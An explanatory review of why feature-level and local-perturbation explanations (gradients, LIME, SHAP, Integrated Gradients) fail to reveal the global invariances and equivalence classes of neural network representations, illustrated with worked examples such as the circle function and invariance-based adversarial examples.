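# Limits of Feature-Level and Local-Perturbation Explanations in Capturing the Global Invariances of Neural Representations

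## What is a global invariance, and what do common explanations describe instead?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Many different photographs can produce the same activations, or activations so close that later layers do not distinguish between them. A network is invariant to a change in the input when that change leaves its activations the same. Recognizing a cup from different angles and in dim light depends on invariance, but a network may also make errors because it is invariant to a difference that matters. Most explanations of networks describe either single features or the effects of small changes to one input. They do not necessarily reveal which inputs, among all those the network might receive, produce the same or nearly the same activations.

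### Representations, tolerance and equivalence classes

The representation of an input x at a given layer is the vector Φ(x), where X is the set of possible inputs and Φ: X → ℝⁿ is the function that the network computes up to that layer. In *Use and usability*, a review of the term "representation" across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) put this usage at the least restrictive of three levels, where any non-constant function of some data counts as a representation of that data. This loose sense leaves open whether the rest of the network uses the information and what the representation represents. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between objects or a bit of texture. The loose sense is enough for invariance, which depends only on which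 inputs Φ maps to the same vector.

Exact invariance to a transformation g means Φ(g·x) = Φ(x), where g·x is the transformed input. Trained networks rarely satisfy this, so in practice one chooses a tolerance ε and requires ‖Φ(g·x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε. Tilting a photograph of a cup by two degrees shifts the activations a little, and whether that counts as invariance depends on ε and the distance measure. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare a network's class probabilities before and after a transformation. Such a measure can be zero even when the activations inside the network differ substantially.

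The equivalence class of x is [x] = {x′ ∈ X : Φ(x′) = Φ(x)}, also called a level set or fibre of Φ. For a photograph of a cup, it contains every input that yields the same activations, whether or not that input shows a cup. If activations only have to match within a tolerance ε, the relation is no longer transitive. When Φ(x) is within ε of Φ(y), and Φ(y) is within ε of Φ(z), Φ(x) and Φ(z) can be 2ε apart, and a long enough chain of such steps could lead from a cup to a bowl. An "approximate equivalence class" therefore needs a reference input, and consists of every input whose activations are within ε of the reference's.

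A group G is a set of transformations that contains the identity (doing nothing), an inverse for each member, and the result of applying any two members in sequence. Rotations of an image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. The orbit of x is the set G·x = {g·x : g ∈ G}. For a picture of a cup, these rotations give an orbit of four images, with the cup upright, on either side and upside down. If Φ is invariant to G, each orbit lies within a single equivalence class. The class may be far larger than the orbit, though. For example, a network that gave every input the same activations would be invariant to every group.

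The cup seen from several angles fits this scheme imperfectly, because the group acts on the cup and the network receives only a picture of it. Walking around the cup brings a hidden handle into view, so no rule that acts on the pixels alone can turn one photograph into the other.

### The averaging argument of 1947

The idea of constructing an invariant by averaging over a group is older than modern neural networks. Pitts and McCulloch (1947), in *How We Know Universals*, asked how a nervous system could recognise a chord regardless of pitch, or a shape regardless of size. Their recipe starts from any numerical measurement f of the input. Apply f to every transformed version of the input and take the mean:

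f_G(x) = (1/N) Σ f(g·x), summed over all N members g of G.

To prove that f_G is invariant, we replace x with h·x, where h is any member of the group. The terms of the sum become f(gh·x). As g runs through the group, gh equals each member exactly once, because undoing h in gh = g′h gives g = g′. The sum therefore has the same N terms, possibly in a different order, so f_G(h·x) = f_G(x).

The proof works for any f, so it guarantees that f_G is invariant but not that it keeps useful information. For example, let f be the brightness of the top-left pixel and let G be all shifts of the image, with pixels that leave one side re-entering at the other. Then f_G is the average brightness of the image, which is invariant to shifts but is also the same for a picture of a cup and for that picture with its pixels scrambled. Dehghani (2026) warns in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* that averaging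 can discard information that is not a nuisance for the task.

Pitts and McCulloch thought that characterising a figure completely required a whole family of averages, computed from different choices of f. This family would generally have as many dimensions as the original sensory sheet. A separate circuit for every measurement and every transformation would take an implausible number of neurons, so they proposed that the brain presents the transformed versions to one circuit in turn, and they guessed that the alpha rhythm does the scanning. They also proposed a mechanism without averaging, in which the eyes turn until a square is centred, so that the view is the same wherever the square first appeared. This is now called canonicalisation.

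Group averaging is still in use. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) applies it to models after training and proves that it cannot raise the expected error under certain assumptions, including that the data distribution has the symmetry being enforced.

### Equivariance and null space

A layer should often preserve information about a transformation. Equivariance means Φ(g·x) = ρ(g)Φ(x), where ρ(g) is a fixed rule for transforming the activations. For example, if the cup moves to the right, the pattern of activity in an early layer moves to the right too. Invariance is the case in which ρ(g) leaves the activations unchanged. In the image encoder that *SEIS* (2026) measures, equivariance falls and invariance rises towards the deeper layers.

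The rule ρ need not be the obvious one. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) passed all 65,536 possible two-tone 4 × 4-pixel images through a simple edge filter. Turning an image by 180° flips the sign of the filter's output. This change is perfectly predictable, but a test that checks whether the output turns the same way as the input would show a large error.

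For a linear map W, the null space {v : Wv = 0} is the set of directions in which the input can move without changing the output, since W(a + v) = Wa. Similarly, moving a cup along the direction of the sunlight leaves its shadow on the table in the same place. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, give the example of a map from three dimensions to two with rows (1, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 5). Its null space is the line through the origin and (8, 1, −5), since 8 + 2 − 10 = 0 and 24 + 1 − 25 = 0, and its equivalence classes are the lines parallel to it. In a nonlinear network, the null directions can change from point to point, so the classes can bend. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021) traces some of them as curves.

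Null spaces in real classifiers are large. The last layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, maps 2,048 activations to 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 independent directions have no effect on the scores. In *Make it SING*, Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026) removed the null-space part of each image's activations, which leaves the scores unchanged. They then translated the original and altered activations into the space of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to see how their meaning differed. For ResNet50, the removal often changed the class meaning. For DinoViT, a network pretrained without labels, class meaning changed much less, while attributes such as background and colour could still vary.

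### Required, built in or learned

People use "invariance" for facts about a task, an architecture or a set of trained weights, which are easy to confuse. A task's invariances depend on its labels, not on any network. For example, reading handwritten digits requires invariance to small shifts but rules out invariance to half-turns, since a 6 would become a 9. A designer can also build an invariance into the architecture so that it holds for any weights. Or the network can learn one in training, typically from data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of each example to the training set.

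An experiment by Santos-Escriche and colleagues shows that the invariances a network learns can differ greatly from those its task requires and those its architecture guarantees. They made five classes of three-dimensional point clouds that differ in topology, for instance in the number of holes, so that stretching and shearing, like rotation, leave the correct label unchanged. They then trained a small transformer on transformed copies. Its architecture guaranteed only that reordering the points would reorder the activations in the same way. Although the task required all of these invariances equally, the network learned invariance to rotation, translation and scaling from few copies. For the groups that include stretching and shearing, accuracy stayed lower and the invariance error higher even with many copies.

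Studies disagree about how far a learned invariance extends. According to *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023), a network can classify a whole orbit correctly without genuine invariance, and what it has learned becomes unreliable when the input distribution shifts. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that invariance generalises mildly to new kinds of data, while *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) reports medium to high generalisation. Santos-Escriche and colleagues varied the size of the transformations instead of the kind of data, and their transformer stayed approximately invariant to rotations, translations and scalings larger than any in training. These studies vary different things, so their results don't flatly contradict one another, but how a network was trained is, on its own, poor evidence of where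 its invariance stops.

### Near one input, or over a whole domain

A local invariance holds around one input x if Φ(x′) stays within ε of Φ(x) for every x′ closer to x than some radius r. A global invariance holds across a domain D if ‖Φ(g·x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in D and every g in G. Local tests can miss a global invariance. For example, a network can be exactly invariant to quarter-turns but change its activations at every angle in between, so testing slight tilts would not reveal the invariance. Schlesinger and colleagues saw an analogous pattern for equivariance when they tested, in half-degree steps, networks with built-in rotation symmetry. The error dropped to zero at the angles where the design guarantees equivariance.

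An equivalence class may also consist of separate pieces. The function x² sends 2 and −2 to the same value, but every path between them passes through inputs with other outputs, so moving from 2 only in ways that preserve the output never leads to −2. The classes that Benfenati and Marta define are connected, because they count two inputs as equivalent only if a path along null directions joins them or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. Distant inputs with the same output can therefore belong to different classes.

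Most of the evidence on whether real networks have disconnected classes concerns decision regions, the sets of inputs that receive the same predicted label, which are much coarser than sets with identical activations. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected if the layers never widen from the input to the last hidden layer, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and covers all real numbers. The proof fails when a layer is wider than its input, because the layer maps the inputs onto a lower-dimensional surface in a larger space, and a connected set in that space can intersect the surface in two separate places. The theorem doesn't cover ResNet50, because its first layer turns 150,528 pixel values into 802,816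 activations.

Experiments have nonetheless found connected regions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports a continuous path within the region between every sampled pair of images with the same predicted label. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) joined same-label images into loops and tried to fill each loop with a surface of inputs that all keep the label. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops across six classifiers, at the resolution they tested. But the inputs along these paths and surfaces need not look like photographs. A region that is connected in pixel space may be disconnected when restricted to natural images, which are probably the inputs that matter for most practical purposes.

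### The two common kinds of explanation

Feature-level explanations describe what one component of a representation, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, responds to. For example, *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) attaches everyday concepts to single directions that it derives from CLIP's weights. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one concept often involves many neurons, and one neuron is often involved in many concepts. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks trained on another network's activations. From an activation vector a, an SAE's encoder computes a long list of coefficients c, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then reconstructs a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a direction from a learned dictionary (many decoders also add a constant vector). The dictionary usually has many more entries than a has dimensions,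 and training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes the aim as extracting interpretable directions, ideally with one meaning each, from dense activations.

Local-perturbation explanations start from one input and its output. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each pixel or word embedding changes slightly. In masking, an analyst covers part of the input and records how much the output changes. To build a surrogate model, the analyst fits a simple model, often linear, to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. A doctor or loan applicant might ask which parts of an input led to a result, and all three methods address that question.

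Feature-level and local-perturbation explanations don't address which inputs share a representation. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) argue in *Making Sense of CNNs* that gradient maps, relevance scores and images that maximally activate a neuron do not explicitly account for a model's invariances. Many inputs map to the same representation, so inverting it has many possible answers, and these methods show at most one.

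The exact values of every coordinate of Φ on every input would determine all the classes, because two inputs belong to the same class exactly when they agree on every coordinate. But a feature label such as "responds to handles" only describes the inputs on which one coordinate is high. It gives little information about which of the remaining inputs share a value of that coordinate.

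## What do gradients and small perturbations reveal about invariance, and what do they miss?

A local-perturbation explanation scores each part of one input. These scores carry some information about invariance, since a part that has no effect on the output should score zero. Inferring an invariance from a zero score is much less safe. Many invariances also involve several parts changing together, as when an object moves across an image, and separate scores describe these invariances poorly.

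### How four common methods compute their scores

Let f(x) be a single number that a network computes from the input x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as its score for one class. The gradient lists its rates of change in each input value:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d).

A small step v changes an output f(x) by about ∇f(x)·v, so a step at right angles to the gradient barely changes it. A representation Φ(x) consists of many numbers, and stacking their gradients as rows gives the Jacobian matrix J(x). The step changes Φ(x) by about J(x)v, so the null directions at x are those in the null space of J(x). An analyst can follow these directions to trace part of an equivalence class.

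LIME is a surrogate method that fits a linear model. Its scores are the coefficients β that minimise the average of (β·x′ − f(x′))² over the altered copies x′, plus a penalty on large coefficients.

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline b, often an all-black image or a row of zeros. It averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x and multiplies by the distance that each feature travels:

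IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It scores the features of x by revealing them one at a time, with values from a background dataset filling in for those still hidden. A feature's score is the average change in output from revealing it, over all possible orders.

Each method depends on choices that users rarely see. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists five: how to represent an absent feature, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, how to perturb, and what quantity to conserve when passing scores back through a network. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

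### A circle that no single explanation shows

The function f(x, y) = x² + y² is the squared distance from the origin. It is invariant to every rotation about the origin, and its equivalence classes are circles centered there, plus the origin itself. At (1, 0), adding 1 to y doubles the output from 1 to 2, even though y looks irrelevant from the gradient (2x, 2y), which is (2, 0) at that point.

The gradient accurately describes how the output changes close to (1, 0). The circle through (1, 0) runs vertically at that point, so a small vertical step stays close to it, and adding 0.01 to y raises the output by only 0.0001. But the functions x² and 2x − 1 also have output 1 and gradient (2, 0) at (1, 0). For x², the equivalence class of (1, 0) is a pair of vertical lines, x = 1 and x = −1. For 2x − 1, it is the single line x = 1. The output and gradient at (1, 0) therefore don't determine whether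 its equivalence class is a circle, two lines or one line.

Larger perturbations do not necessarily help. If LIME samples its altered copies from a round Gaussian cloud centred on (1, 0), copies with y = 0.5 and y = −0.5 are equally common and have equally high outputs. The best linear fit therefore gives y a coefficient of zero, however wide the cloud is. A linear surrogate cannot represent an output that rises whichever way y moves.

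With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the scores (x², y²). SHAP's scores depend on the background data and on how it fills in hidden features. Suppose the background points are spread evenly around the circle of radius 1. Marginal SHAP draws a hidden coordinate without regard to the known one, while conditional SHAP draws only values compatible with it. Three points on that circle, all with output 1, then get these scores:

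| Method | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.36, 0.64) |
| Marginal SHAP | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.14, 0.14) |
| Conditional SHAP | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Someone who saw only the Integrated Gradients scores for (1, 0) might conclude that f depends only on x, and someone who saw only those for (0, 1) might conclude that it depends only on y. The scores add up to 1 at all three points, but this sum is just the output of f. Conditional SHAP scores are all zero because every background point has output 1, so learning a coordinate never changes the expected output. These scores are the same at all three points, but they would also be zero for a constant function.

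Moving the baseline to (0, 1), which is on the same circle as the input (1, 0), changes the Integrated Gradients scores to (1, −1). The function has the same value at the input and the baseline, yet both features get large scores, which cancel.

### Many behaviours behind one attribution

The circle might seem a contrived case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result about methods that satisfy two axioms:

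- **Completeness:** the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline inputs.
- **Linearity:** if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then feature j gets the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model.

SHAP satisfies both, and so does Integrated Gradients for reasonably smooth functions. The plain gradient and LIME do not. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough. If a user wants to know how the output depends on feature j within a distance δ of its current value, the set must include functions that behave in any of the ways the user is considering inside that range and continue as piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Finally, the theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the range.

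An example with one feature shows why many models then share a score. The input is 0, the baseline is 1.5 and the range of interest is −0.5 to 0.5. Model A rises with slope 1 across the range, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the baseline. Model B is the negative of A, and Model C is zero everywhere. All three output 0 at both the input and the baseline, so by completeness the feature's score is 0 in each. But increasing the feature from 0 within the range raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. Changing a model's slope between 0.5 and 1.5 can produce any other score without altering the model inside the range. With several features, linearity allows the same construction for each one separately.

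Any rule for reading the scores must treat A and B the same way. Suppose a rule labels a model "falling" with probability h when the score is 0. It is then right about B with probability h and about A with probability 1 − h, which a weighted coin could match. This is why, in the theorem, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two kinds of model add up to at most 1.

Insensitivity to one feature is about the simplest local invariance, but under the theorem's assumptions, a SHAP score of zero does not establish even that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

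#### Why a distant baseline can make things worse

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be less informative than the gradient about a small range around the input, even though they use more of the function. Suppose the range in the example shrinks from 0.5 to 0.001, with A now climbing to 0.001 before it descends to the baseline. All three models still score 0, although their gradients at the input are 1, −1 and 0. Almost the whole path from the baseline now lies outside the range that the user asked about, and changes in the function there can cancel the effect of its slope near the input.

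Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can perfectly separate nearly flat models from steeper ones over a small enough range, but that methods that are both complete and linear still cannot. How small the range must be depends on how quickly a model's slope changes, which a single gradient does not measure.

#### What happens with trained networks

The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every model in a rich class, but training might favour models on which attributions work well. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the true effect on the output. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the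 output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. The gradient, a smoothed version of the gradient, and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

The image result is the weaker evidence because the tests treated single pixels as features, although few people read a heatmap one pixel at a time, and the SHAP scores came from an approximation that masks groups of pixels. The tabular data are a fairer test, and contrived functions can't easily explain why SHAP and Integrated Gradients failed there.

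### Many attributions behind one set of predictions

Retraining can also change an attribution while leaving the predictions much the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP score across a dataset. They define three properties:

- A **faithful** ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model relies more on j.
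- A **stable** ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- A **complete** ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and retraining can produce models that rely on them in opposite orders. Suppose one model relies more on feature j and another more on feature k. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say j. A stable ranking must then put j first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

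The theorem assumes the conflict, so its practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order of two features by importance. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted decision-tree models, differing only in their random seed, on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features changed order in more than 10% of the models. In a simulation of loan decisions, the top reason for denial depended on the choice of model for 43% of rejected applicants. Correlation alone does not make the order unstable. In real loan data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age mattered about three times as much. The survey used only tree models, so it does not establish how common such reversals are in neural networks.

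Retrained models can make the same predictions on the available data and still have different invariances. Suppose x₁ = x₂ throughout the data. The functions 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ then make identical predictions on it, but their equivalence classes in the plane are vertical, diagonal and horizontal lines, so a faithful attribution should differ between them. Caraker and colleagues propose to remedy the disagreement by averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may be the right thing to tell a regulator, but it need not match the equivalence classes of any network in use.

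### Do explanations respect a symmetry that the model has?

When an analyst knows that a model is invariant to a group G, that knowledge can serve as a test of explanations. If shifting a photograph leaves a network's output the same, then the heatmap for the shifted photograph should be the original heatmap, shifted. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned this requirement into two scores. For an explanation e(x) they compute

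Equiv(e, x) = average over g in G of s[e(g·x), g·e(x)],

Inv(e, x) = average over g in G of s[e(g·x), e(x)],

where s measures similarity and equals 1 for a perfect match. The equivariance score suits heatmaps, which should move with the input. The invariance score suits explanations that name influential training examples or the concepts present in the input, since a shift should not change these.

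On the circle, the gradient rotates with the input. The rotation that takes (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) also takes the gradient at the first point, (2, 0), to the gradient at the second, (1.2, 1.6). Integrated Gradients scores from a zero baseline do not always rotate with the input. A half-turn takes (1, 0) to (−1, 0), but the scores stay at (1, 0) instead of becoming (−1, 0). Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that Integrated Gradients is equivariant if the symmetry leaves the baseline unchanged and only reorders the input values. Shifting an image with wrap-around meets the second condition because it only reorders the pixels. Rotating the point (x, y) generally mixes the two coordinates, so the guarantee does not apply.

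One study tested networks with built-in invariances on heartbeat recordings, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, film reviews and pictures of clothing. Heatmap methods with randomly chosen baselines often failed to preserve these invariances. In one case, a network gave a T-shirt and a shifted copy exactly the same probability, but a variant of SHAP produced clearly different heatmaps for them. Methods that use the model's loss to find influential training examples were always invariant. Methods that use internal activations, including those that detect concepts, were reliably invariant only when applied to invariant layers.

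If an explanation fails the invariance test, we can fix it by averaging e(g·x) over all g in G, just as Pitts and McCulloch averaged measurements in 1947. The result is invariant for the same reason, and it carries the same risk of losing useful information.

Most trained networks are only nearly invariant, and their gradients can fail to reflect that invariance. As one image classifier trained, its predictions stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections while the equivariance of its gradients collapsed. Adding 0.01·sin(1000y) to the circle function shows how this can happen. The output changes by at most 0.01, so the function is still invariant to rotation within a tolerance of 0.02, but its gradient at (1, 0) changes from (2, 0) to (2, 10). A noisy or inconsistent heatmap is therefore weak evidence against approximate invariance, because a function's slopes can be arbitrarily large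 even when its values are tightly bounded.

A perfect invariance score is not strong evidence that an explanation is good, because an explanation that was the same for every input would also get one. Analysts must also name the group in advance, so they can use the scores to check explanations against a known invariance but not to discover an unknown one.

### When one local explanation is enough

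Defenders of attribution can reply that it was designed for simpler models and narrower questions. For a linear model f(x) = w·x + c, the gradient is w everywhere and each equivalence class is a flat set perpendicular to w, so one gradient describes every class. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient is exact until the input crosses into another piece. The gradient may therefore be enough for a loan applicant who can raise her income by 1%.

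In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied how simple a model must be for this reply to work on tabular data. They start with all the functions that the model might be, given what the user knows about it. Seeing the prediction at x rules some of them out, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, with positive probability, it reduces the number of ways the remaining functions could label a random sample of inputs.

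By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative when the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP does so for trees of limited depth. The circle function illustrates the difference. Given only that f is differentiable, with output 1 and gradient (2, 0) at (1, 0), its value at (1, 1) could be anything. Given also that its second derivative in any direction is at most 2 in size, the value at (1, 1) must lie between 0 and 2. (It is 2.)

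The reply is therefore sound for small changes and for models with known limits on their complexity. But a heatmap does not establish such a limit, so someone has to do that separately. Collecting more heatmaps does not remove this need, because Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations.

### Querying the model instead

A practitioner can also skip attribution and run the model on the inputs in question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this and calculate how many queries it takes to find out whether a group of features affects the output at all within a given range, assuming a limit on how steep the model can be. For ten features, such as ten pixels where a watermark might appear, roughly 20,000 random queries would detect a 1% effect on the output about 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This estimate applies when the largest effect lies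 well inside the tested range, not at its edge.

The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. By the same formula, 20 features would need about 200 million queries. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no querying method can avoid this exponential growth without knowing more about the model's structure. Searching exhaustively for everything a network ignores is infeasible for ordinary images.

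Checking a specific invariance takes far less computation if the answer only has to hold for typical inputs. One can draw an input x and a transformation g at random and compare f(g·x) with f(x). If 3,000 of these checks all pass, the failure rate for pairs drawn this way is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, regardless of how many pixels the images have. The test gives direct evidence about a global invariance, which no single attribution does. It provides little evidence about rare failures, including adversarial examples, or about transformations that nobody thought to try.

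Gradients at many points can also support a claim about a global invariance, provided that the analyst has a particular continuous transformation in mind. For example, rotation moves the point (x, y) in the direction (−y, x), so a differentiable function is invariant to rotation exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to (−y, x) at every point. For x² + y², the dot product is (2x)(−y) + (2y)(x) = 0 everywhere. Invariance to quarter-turns alone has to be tested with direct queries, because quarter-turns include no small steps to differentiate along.

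### Interactions and pooled scores

Ordinary attributions give each feature a separate score, so a natural improvement is to score combinations of features. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, apply Integrated Gradients to its own output. The first pass gives a score aᵢ for each feature. The second divides each of these into scores aᵢⱼ for pairs, the third gives scores for triples, and so on. They tested the method on a model fitted to 500 samples from the function

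3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈,

with added noise. The method recovered the pairs and triples that are multiplied together. Applied to house prices in Taipei, it indicated that distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude acted jointly.

Second-order scores do not reveal the circle's rotation invariance either. Butler and colleagues show that the score for a pair of different features is zero whenever the function is a sum of one-feature terms, as x² + y² is. At (1, 0), the second-order scores are 1 for x with itself and 0 for every other pair. The function is invariant to rotation because a fall in x² offsets a rise in y², and this trade-off does not count as an interaction. Whether two features interact also depends on the choice of coordinates. The product xy has an interaction, but in the coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y it becomes (u² − v²)/4, which has no interaction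 even though its equivalence classes are the same curves.

Plain second derivatives do better here. At (1, 0) the second derivative is 2 in both x and y, so y matters for larger steps. Together with the output and the gradient, these values reproduce x² + y² exactly, including the circle. This works only because the function is quadratic, which a user would have to know beforehand.

Another option is to pool explanations over many inputs. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, use a segmentation model to find named parts of each image, such as "mane" or "watermark". They average the heatmap within each part, and average each part's score across images. When they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs, the watermark averaged 0.0135, against 0.0051 for the mane. Grouping heatmaps by position would probably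 have split the watermark into one cluster for each corner. Pooling also revealed cases where reliance on watermarks had little effect on accuracy, which ordinary testing could easily miss.

Part-level scores are useful for finding out what a network relies on, as long as someone has named the part and the segmentation model can detect it. They are less useful for finding out what the network ignores, because Hinns and Martens let positive and negative scores within a part cancel before taking the absolute value. A part with strong but opposing effects can therefore look unimportant.

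Functions with different invariances can also have the same pooled gradient scores. Averaged around the circle of radius 1, the absolute gradient of x² + y² is about 1.27 for both x and y, which corrects the impression that y is irrelevant. However, the linear function 1.27x + 1.27y has the same pooled scores, and its equivalence classes are straight lines rather than circles.

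## Can a network pass small-perturbation tests and still ignore differences that matter?

Gradients and masks show how much a small change to an input alters the output. Engineers usually want that effect to be small, so they test image classifiers by searching for slight changes to a photograph that alter the predicted label. A network can pass such a test because it recognises what the photograph shows, or because it ignores differences that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of a classifier that labels every picture "cup", which would pass perfectly because no change to the input could alter its answer.

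### Two opposite errors

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network err. In the best-known kind, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a cup makes the network answer "bowl", although people still see a cup. In the opposite kind, an edit makes people see a bowl while the network still answers "cup".

Let f(x) be the network's label for x and O(x) the label that people give it, and suppose that the two agree on the original input x. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, consider altered inputs x* within a distance ε of x:

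- A **sensitivity-based** adversarial example has f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x).
- An **invariance-based** adversarial example has f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x). People must still recognise x* as a member of some class, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count.

A network can resist small perturbations and still ignore differences that matter. One example is a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every pixel pure black or pure white, depending on whether it is darker or brighter than mid-grey. Most pixels in these images are already nearly black or nearly white, so this step usually removes even large changes to them. But it also removes dark grey strokes on the black background that turn a white 1 into a 4. People see the 4, while the rest of the network receives the same black-and-white 1 as before.

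The same network can make both sensitivity and invariance errors. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues considers points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a classifier that tells the spheres apart by distance from the centre, computed without 10 of the coordinates. It is almost always right on random points because those 10 coordinates usually contribute little to the distance. Shifting length from the other coordinates of an outer point to the ignored ones keeps it on the outer sphere but changes the answer to "inner", a sensitivity error. Adding length to the ignored coordinates of an inner point moves it to the outer sphere without changing the answer, an invariance error. Each attack works from only one of the spheres, so testing with only one kind would miss the other error.

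### Why one radius cannot fit the boundary

Imagine a map on which every point is an image, with a vertical line separating cups on the left from bowls on the right. One cup, P, lies 1 cm to the left of the line, and another, Q, lies 3 cm further left. A circle of radius 1 cm around P contains only cups but excludes Q, so a network that is stable throughout the circle may still misclassify Q. A circle of radius 3 cm around P reaches Q but also includes bowls up to 2 cm beyond the line. A network that is stable throughout this larger circle must label those bowls as cups.

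A radius around an image could separate its class from the others if the distance measure placed each image closer to every member of its own class than to any member of another class. Tramèr and colleagues call such a measure aligned, and pixel distances are not aligned. In one example, adding barely visible noise to a photograph of a tennis ball moved the image a straight-line distance of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry moved it only 23.2. Any radius large enough to include the noisy image therefore also includes the strawberry image.

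They also proved that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Given such a distance, we could store one example of each class and classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance, which is 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

### Changing the picture while the logits stay fixed

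The geometric argument doesn't show how much real networks ignore. To find out, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier that discards nothing until its last step. It turns an image of d numbers into d activations, F(x) = (z_s, z_n), through steps that can each be reversed exactly. The first part, z_s, contains one logit for each class, a score that the network converts into a probability. The classifier doesn't use the second part, z_n, called the nuisance variables.

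They combined the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s from image A, z_n from image B).

The resulting image looked like B but had exactly the same logits as A, so the classifier gave both the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet18, a common network at the time. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in ResNet152, a larger network that cannot be run backwards, by adjusting images in 3,000 small steps until their logits nearly matched those of an unrelated picture.

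The invertible network gives each image its own full set of activations, so all of the invariance arises when the classifier drops z_n. Varying z_n while holding z_s fixed produces the entire equivalence class of the logits. This class must be huge, because 1,000 numbers cannot distinguish all possible images, but it is surprising that it contains recognisable pictures of so many other things. These pictures are synthetic, though, and the network classified about 70% of real photographs correctly, so the experiment does not measure how often the network confuses one real object with another.

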